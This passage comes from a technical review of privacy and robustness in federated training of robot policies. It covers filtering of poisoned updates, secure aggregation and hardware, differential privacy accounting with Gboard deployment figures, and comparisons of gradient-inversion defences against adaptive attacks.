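Another way to limit a client's influence is to let it send only the sign of each change, plus or minus. The server adds up the masked signs and follows the majority. A faulty client then has no more influence than any other, but the updates no longer include how large each change should be.

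Kasyap and colleagues' PRoVeFL can apply more elaborate filters to hidden updates, including Krum and a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values. Clients divide their encrypted updates among several servers. The servers calculate statistics, such as the distances between updates, in encrypted form and decrypt them only after they have been multiplied by a secret random number. For example, distances of 3, 4 and 40 multiplied by 17 become 51, 68 and 680. The order stays the same, so the servers can identify an update that is far from the others and do the computationally heavy comparisons without encryption.

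The updates stay hidden as long as at least one server is honest, so each company in a federation could run its own server. Kasyap and colleagues report that their system runs up to 100 times faster than Prio and up to 10 times faster than ELSA, two earlier systems that also divide trust among servers. The servers can still work out the ratios between the distances, since 680 is about 13 times 51 just as 40 is about 13 times 3. Their filters also have the same difficulty with unusual but honest sites.

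Clients may also want proof that the server filtered updates fairly, especially if a competitor runs it. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), the server measures how closely each update's direction matches that of all the updates combined, and excludes those below a threshold. It then publishes a proof that it followed this rule, without revealing the updates or how many it rejected. Under several poisoning attacks, average accuracy fell by less than 4%, and the proofs took minutes to produce and check.

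In this system, however, the server sees every update. Lesaignoux and colleagues set that problem aside as too much for one paper. They explain that sorting and comparing hidden numbers is slow because the program has to do the maximum amount of work every time. Otherwise, the time a comparison takes could reveal something about the numbers.

Secure hardware avoids much of this conflict, because a program inside it can examine individual updates without showing them to anyone. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite an earlier system, SEAR, that filters updates this way. Guo, Vaswani and colleagues (2024) put the hardware at the client and use it to prove that the client ran the agreed training program, including steps such as removing personal information from the data. This would catch a company that skips a step to save money, but not a robot with a badly calibrated wrist, because the robot runs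 the agreed program on wrong data.

A federation can also test each new policy in simulation before sending it to real robots, and return to the previous version if performance drops. These tests need only the finished model, so they work with secure aggregation, but they are unlikely to find a backdoor whose trigger nobody thought to test. Each site can also limit its robots' speed and force through controls separate from the policy, so a bad update cannot override those limits.

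## What does adding noise guarantee, and can robot learning afford it?

Adding random noise during training can limit how much the combined updates and the finished policy reveal about any one participant, which secure aggregation can't do. This guarantee, called differential privacy, holds no matter what the attacker already knows or what attacks are invented later. Google can tolerate the noise in its phone keyboard models because thousands of phones take part in each round. Four or five companies training a large robot policy would have far fewer updates to combine, so the same guarantee would require more noise relative to the combined update, and hardly anyone has measured how much that would hurt the policy's performance.

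### What ε and δ mean

Differential privacy compares two training runs that differ only in whether they include one participant's data. Call the two datasets *D* and *D*′, and let *A* be the training algorithm, including its random choices. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible results,

P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *E*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*A*(*D*′) ∈ *E*) + δ.

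A small ε means that adding someone's data hardly changes the probability of any result, so the result can't reveal much about them. For example, suppose someone tests whether a policy trained on a particular demonstration, and accepts one false alarm per thousand. If δ is negligible, ε limits how often the test can recognise a demonstration that the policy did train on:

| ε | exp(ε) | Highest possible detection rate |
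|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu describes ε = 10 as a reasonable guarantee and ε = 1 as a strong one, provided δ is small. At ε = 10 the formula puts almost no limit on what an attacker could learn, but it covers the worst case, in which the attacker knows all the other data. Real attacks usually reveal much less.

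δ is roughly the probability that the limit fails. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of participants. With 1,000 demonstrations and a δ of 0.001, an algorithm could publish one random demonstration in full and still satisfy the definition.

### Clip, add noise, average and count

A federation can add differential privacy to FedAvg in four steps:

1. Each client shortens its update to a length of at most *C*. If *C* is 1, the update (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). This is called clipping.
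2. The server adds up the clipped updates, then adds a random number to every coordinate of the sum. The numbers come from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation *zC*, where *z* is the noise multiplier.
3. The server divides the result by the number of clients and applies it to the shared model.
4. The server adds the round's privacy cost to a running total, and training stops when the total reaches an agreed limit.

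Clipping matters because no fixed amount of noise can hide an update of unlimited size. Suppose the sum would be 0 without a client and 1 with it, and the noise has standard deviation 1. A noisy sum of 2 is 4.5 times as likely with the client as without it, and a noisy sum of 5 is 90 times as likely. Such large results are rare, and the guarantee uses δ to allow for them.

For counting, engineers often use a different unit, ρ, because its values simply add up. A client that takes part in one round with independent noise uses 1/(2*z*²), or 0.5 if *z* is 1. A standard formula converts the total into an upper limit on ε:

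ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

With a δ of 0.00001, one round gives an ε of 5.3. If the client takes part in 100 rounds, ρ rises to 50 and ε to 98. Keeping ε at 5.3 over those 100 rounds would require ten times as much noise in every round.

### One demonstration or a whole site

The guarantee depends on what counts as one participant's data. *Communication and Energy Efficient Wireless Federated Learning with Intrinsic Privacy* (2023) distinguishes record-level privacy, where the two datasets being compared differ in one training example, from client-level privacy, where they differ in everything one client holds.

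For robots, the privacy guarantee should treat a whole demonstration as one record. Standard training software clips the gradient of each example, which for a robot policy is often a single frame. The resulting guarantee is weaker for a group of frames, because the ε for a group is the ε for one frame times the number of frames. The demonstrations in Duan and colleagues' simulated benchmark average about 160 frames, so an ε of 0.1 per frame becomes an ε of about 16 per demonstration.

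An ε of 1 per demonstration becomes an ε of 50 for a site that contributes 50 demonstrations. Record-level privacy could therefore protect a family that appears in one recording but fail to hide that a factory handles glass vials in many of its recordings.

Client-level privacy would cover the factory's secret, but it conflicts with one of the main reasons for training together. Suppose only one site has demonstrations of a task, and a policy trained without that site succeeds at it 5% of the time. With a client-level ε of 1 and a negligible δ, a policy trained with the site can succeed at most 13.6% of the time (5% × 2.718). A better algorithm cannot raise this limit. A strong client-level guarantee works only for skills that several clients can teach, and in many of the robot experiments so far, each client had its own tasks.

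### Who adds the noise

If the server adds the noise, it sees the clients' updates first. The noise then protects clients from each other and from users of the finished policy, but not from the server.

Each client can instead add enough noise to protect its own update before sending it. This hides the update even from the server, but the noise adds up across clients. If 1,000 clients each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total noise has a standard deviation of about 32, compared with 1 if a trusted server adds the noise once.

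With secure aggregation, each client can add a small share of the noise, because the server sees only the sum. If four clients each add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1. But if three of them collude, they can subtract their own noise, leaving the fourth protected only by the noise it added itself. A malicious server could do the same by inventing clients, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) calls scalable defences against this an open problem. Google used shared noise to train models that suggest text selections on Android, but the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee.

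Secure hardware can avoid this problem because a program inside it can add the noise once, out of the operator's sight. In the 2026 keyboard system built by Daly and colleagues, outsiders can check the published program that adds the noise, whereas users previously had to trust Google's description of this step.

### Five companies or a thousand homes

The number of clients matters so much because the server divides the noise by it. The LoRA adapter for π0.5 has about 120 million parameters if each takes two bytes. With *C* = 1 and *z* = 1, the noise added to the sum has a length of about √120,000,000, or 10,954, before that division, while the average of the clipped updates has a length of at most 1.

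| Clients in a round | Length of the noise in the average |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2,190 |
| 100 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 11 |
| 6,500 | 1.7 |

Differences between clients make the ratio worse. If five clients' updates each have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, their average has a length of about 0.45. Clipping also shrinks the largest update most, and that update may come from the site with the most unusual task. *Towards the Flatter Landscape and Better Generalization in Federated Learning* (2023) warns that clipping and noise can severely reduce performance when models are large or clients' data differ.

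Protecting single demonstrations requires less noise, because there are more of them. Duan and colleagues' eight simulated clients had 1,693 demonstrations in total. If all the demonstrations contributed to one step and a trusted server added the noise, the noise in the average would have a length of about 6.5. If each site added its own noise, the length would be about 18.

Training fewer parameters also shrinks the total noise, but only in proportion to the square root of the number trained. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a private federated version of LoRA that shares far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. Freezing one of the two LoRA factors would reduce the length of the noise vector for five clients from 2,190 to about 1,550. It would also keep the noise in one factor from multiplying the noise in the other.

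### Why long noise need not ruin a model

The noise vector can be longer than the clients' average update without hiding it, because the noise is spread over every direction in which the parameters can move. With five clients, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.2 in any single direction. If all five updates have length 1 and point the same way, the shared model moves by 1 in that direction, give or take 0.2.

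The rest of the noise goes in directions that may hardly affect what the robot does. The harm depends on how steeply the loss rises in those directions, which can't be determined from the length alone. Pretraining may help if it leaves the model in a region where small changes have little effect.

Noise also partly cancels over time. If the clients' updates point in the same direction for 100 rounds, their sum grows a hundredfold, while the sum of independent noise grows only about tenfold. A smaller server learning rate makes more use of this cancellation, but it requires more rounds, and each extra round uses up some of the privacy budget.

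The server can also choose noise that partly cancels across rounds. If it adds 3 in one round and −2 in the next, the noise hides each round's update well, but only 1 remains in the model. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) proves that this can give better results for the same privacy, and Google's keyboard training relies on correlated noise.

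Those keyboard models show that training can tolerate noise longer than the signal. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models of 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters with a noise multiplier of 7 and 6,500 phones per round. By the same calculation as above, their noise was roughly 1.7 to 2.7 times as long as the longest possible signal. With the same multiplier, a 120-million-parameter adapter would need about 28,000 clients per round to keep the ratio at 2.7. Five companies with a multiplier of 1 could train fewer than 200 parameters at that ratio. A large policy might still train successfully with five clients, but those conditions are very far from any in which anyone has shown success.

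### What phones paid for it

Early experiments suggested that client-level privacy was practical in large federations. Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, found only a minor loss of performance with enough clients. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, reported that with many users, privacy required more computation but did not lower accuracy. In 2022 Google put a model trained with client-level privacy into its Spanish keyboard. Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) describes it as, to the company's knowledge, the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal differential privacy guarantee.

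Xu and colleagues then trained more than twenty keyboard models. For American English, Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese, the new models predicted the next word about as accurately as the neural networks they replaced, which had been trained without differential privacy. The models that rank candidate words had an ε between 5.1 and 9.6, with a δ of one in ten billion.

One of their comparisons shows that using more phones per round can strengthen privacy with almost no loss of accuracy, though it takes more computation. Training with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 gave about the same final quality as training with 6,500 phones per round and a multiplier of 7. The noise in the average is the same in both cases, but with 6,500 phones the sum that contains each update has 13 times as much noise.

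Smaller populations got weaker guarantees. With an estimated 16.6 million phones, the Brazilian model had a ρ of 0.45 after 3,600 rounds, and no phone took part more than three times. In Portugal, with about 830,000 phones, ρ was 1.86 after only 530 rounds, because the same phone could take part up to eight times. Robot companies that join every round would take part far more often, hundreds of times each.

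Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google had launched more than thirty such models, with ε from 0.99 to 13.69. They put the practical limit for training on phones at 10 to 20 million parameters.

The 2026 system can schedule the phones' data more evenly because it collects all of it before training starts. For one English model, each phone's data contributed to at most three rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart, compared with at most eight rounds, at least 561 apart, under the old system. Daly and colleagues needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 to reach a ρ of 0.232 in 5,000 rounds, compared with 9.54 under the old system.

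The best model in their live test had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the one already in use. They describe this as a privacy budget three times smaller. ε falls proportionally less, from about 8.3 to 4.7 by the formula above if δ is one in ten billion.

### Does the noise stop reconstruction?

Even a fairly weak guarantee can stop a known attack. In *Differential Privacy*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025) tested gradient matching on a small network, using handwritten digits. The attack recovered recognisable digits without protection, but produced only noise under record-level privacy at a representative ε such as 8. This attack was easy to stop, since the researchers struggled to make it work reliably even on unprotected data.

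They measured the effect on accuracy separately, by training models to tell photographs of hot dogs from other food:

| Model | No privacy | ε = 25 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained from scratch | 58.4% | 59.8% | 56.2% |
| ResNet-50, final layer only | 88.6% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| DINOv2, final layer only | 97.2% | 96.8% | 96.4% |

DINOv2, a strongly pretrained vision transformer, lost less than one percentage point. A robot policy with a frozen backbone might benefit similarly, but only the final layer of these models was trained, which in ResNet-50 has a few thousand parameters. A robot's action head is much larger and has to produce precise movements rather than a yes-or-no answer.

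The researchers also tested a variant that is supposed to make the noise proportional to each parameter. It raised accuracy slightly in all three models, but the attack recovered the digits as well as if there had been no protection. This is because the variant's formula replaces the noise with a small penalty in the training loss. The gradient therefore contains no added randomness, and a gradient determined entirely by the data can't be differentially private.

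### Almost no evidence from robots

Very few experiments have applied differential privacy to robot policies, and no published work seems to report the success rate of a camera-based manipulation policy trained with a sound privacy guarantee. Zhang and colleagues state that their RoboFL system offers no formal guarantee and that its updates may still leak information.

The closest experiment is a surgical simulation in *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Robotic-Assisted Surgery*. Hafeez, Mulkana and colleagues (2025) combined noise with encryption for three simulated hospitals, each with 100 artificial examples. They report 60% less privacy leakage than centralised training and an accuracy loss of about 1.5%.

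This shows little about whether robots can tolerate the noise that differential privacy adds. The policy received five numbers and output three, so it was tiny compared with one that processes camera images. The published algorithm adds noise without first clipping the gradients, so one unusual example could have an unlimited effect and the stated ε of 1 is not a valid guarantee. Hafeez and colleagues measured leakage with a formula they chose rather than by attacking the updates. Their results do show that accuracy falls as noise and differences between hospitals increase, and falls most when both are high.

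Researchers could usefully test this by fine-tuning π0.5 on LIBERO with demonstration-level privacy at several values of ε and counting successful trials. Stacking tasks would be especially informative, because ordinary averaging already degrades performance on them the most. A manufacturer with thousands of similar home robots would be the natural candidate for client-level privacy, because its federation would resemble Google's more than a group of factories does.

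### Cheaper defences without a guarantee

Many defences change the gradient just enough to disrupt known attacks. Pruning sends only the largest entries and sets the rest to zero, which also compresses the update. Soteria hides selected entries in one fully connected layer. Gradient dropout removes entries at random. Clients can also add noise, but too little to give a meaningful ε.

In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) compared these defences and proposed a new one, NODE. It adds noise only at right angles to the gradient and reduces the noise as the gradient shrinks during training. Ordinary noise stays the same size, so it increasingly dominates the small gradients late in training. With NODE's main setting, the noise is 4.9 times as long as the gradient.

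Three simulated clients each took one step on 16 small photographs per round. The table shows similarity between reconstructions and originals, where 1 means identical, for Zhu and colleagues' 2019 attack and for CI-Net, a 2023 attack that uses a large image-generating network:

| Defence | Accuracy | 2019 attack | CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Pruning 90% of entries | 89.7% | 0.03 | 0.85 |
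| Noise, scale 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Noise, scale 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Gradient dropout | 87.8% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| NODE | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Pruning would have seemed nearly perfect if tested only against the 2019 attack. The smaller amount of noise lowered accuracy by four points but barely affected CI-Net. Results also varied between datasets. On chest X-rays, CI-Net's reconstructions scored 0.96 with Soteria and 0.95 without any defence.

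NODE had the best combination of accuracy and protection here. A stronger setting lowered CI-Net's score to 0.08 and accuracy to 89.3%. The conditions favoured the attacker, with a single local step and a type of network known to leak, so the defences might differ less in a robot federation that takes hundreds of local steps.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

A defence without a guarantee has been tested only against the attacks people have tried, and an attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it. Against pruning, the attacker can ignore the zeros and match only the entries the client sent. The network in Ren and Zhang's tests has about 11 million parameters, so pruning 90% still leaves about a million numbers, while the 16 photographs contain only 49,152 values. Against Soteria, the attacker can leave out the one altered layer and match the others.

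In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked the next-word model in Google's keyboard and recovered, with high accuracy, the words people typed. They found that neither adding small amounts of local noise nor training on small batches was an effective defence.

Ren and Zhang tested NODE against five existing attacks, none of which was designed to defeat it. They also claim that NODE has the same privacy budget as ordinary noise, assuming that no example's gradient is much longer than the average gradient. That assumption fails when gradients cancel, as they did in the earlier example at a gripper height of 3, where the two sites' gradients were 3 and −3 and their average was zero.

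The claim has a more basic problem. NODE always makes the protected gradient a fixed number of times longer than the original, so anyone can calculate the original's exact length. Its noise is also perpendicular to the original, which lets an attacker check a guess. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) and the client sends (1, 4.9). Multiplying the sent gradient by the correct guess, entry by entry, and adding the results gives 1, the guess's squared length. The wrong guess (0.6, 0.8) has the same squared length but gives 4.5. Differential privacy forbids such a test, because under its definition no result that is possible under one dataset can almost certainly rule out another.

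This test would be more useful to a former employee who has copies of a company's demonstrations than to a stranger who has to reconstruct them. The attacker would need the right gradient for the whole batch, and Ren and Zhang's experiments don't include such an attack.

A malicious server could also reduce NODE's noise by sending the same model 100 times to a client that always computes its gradient on all its data. Averaging the 100 replies would shrink the noise from 4.9 times the gradient's length to about half its length. Ordinary Gaussian noise averages out too, but a client that adds its own noise and tracks the privacy loss from each reply would stop answering once it reached its limit.
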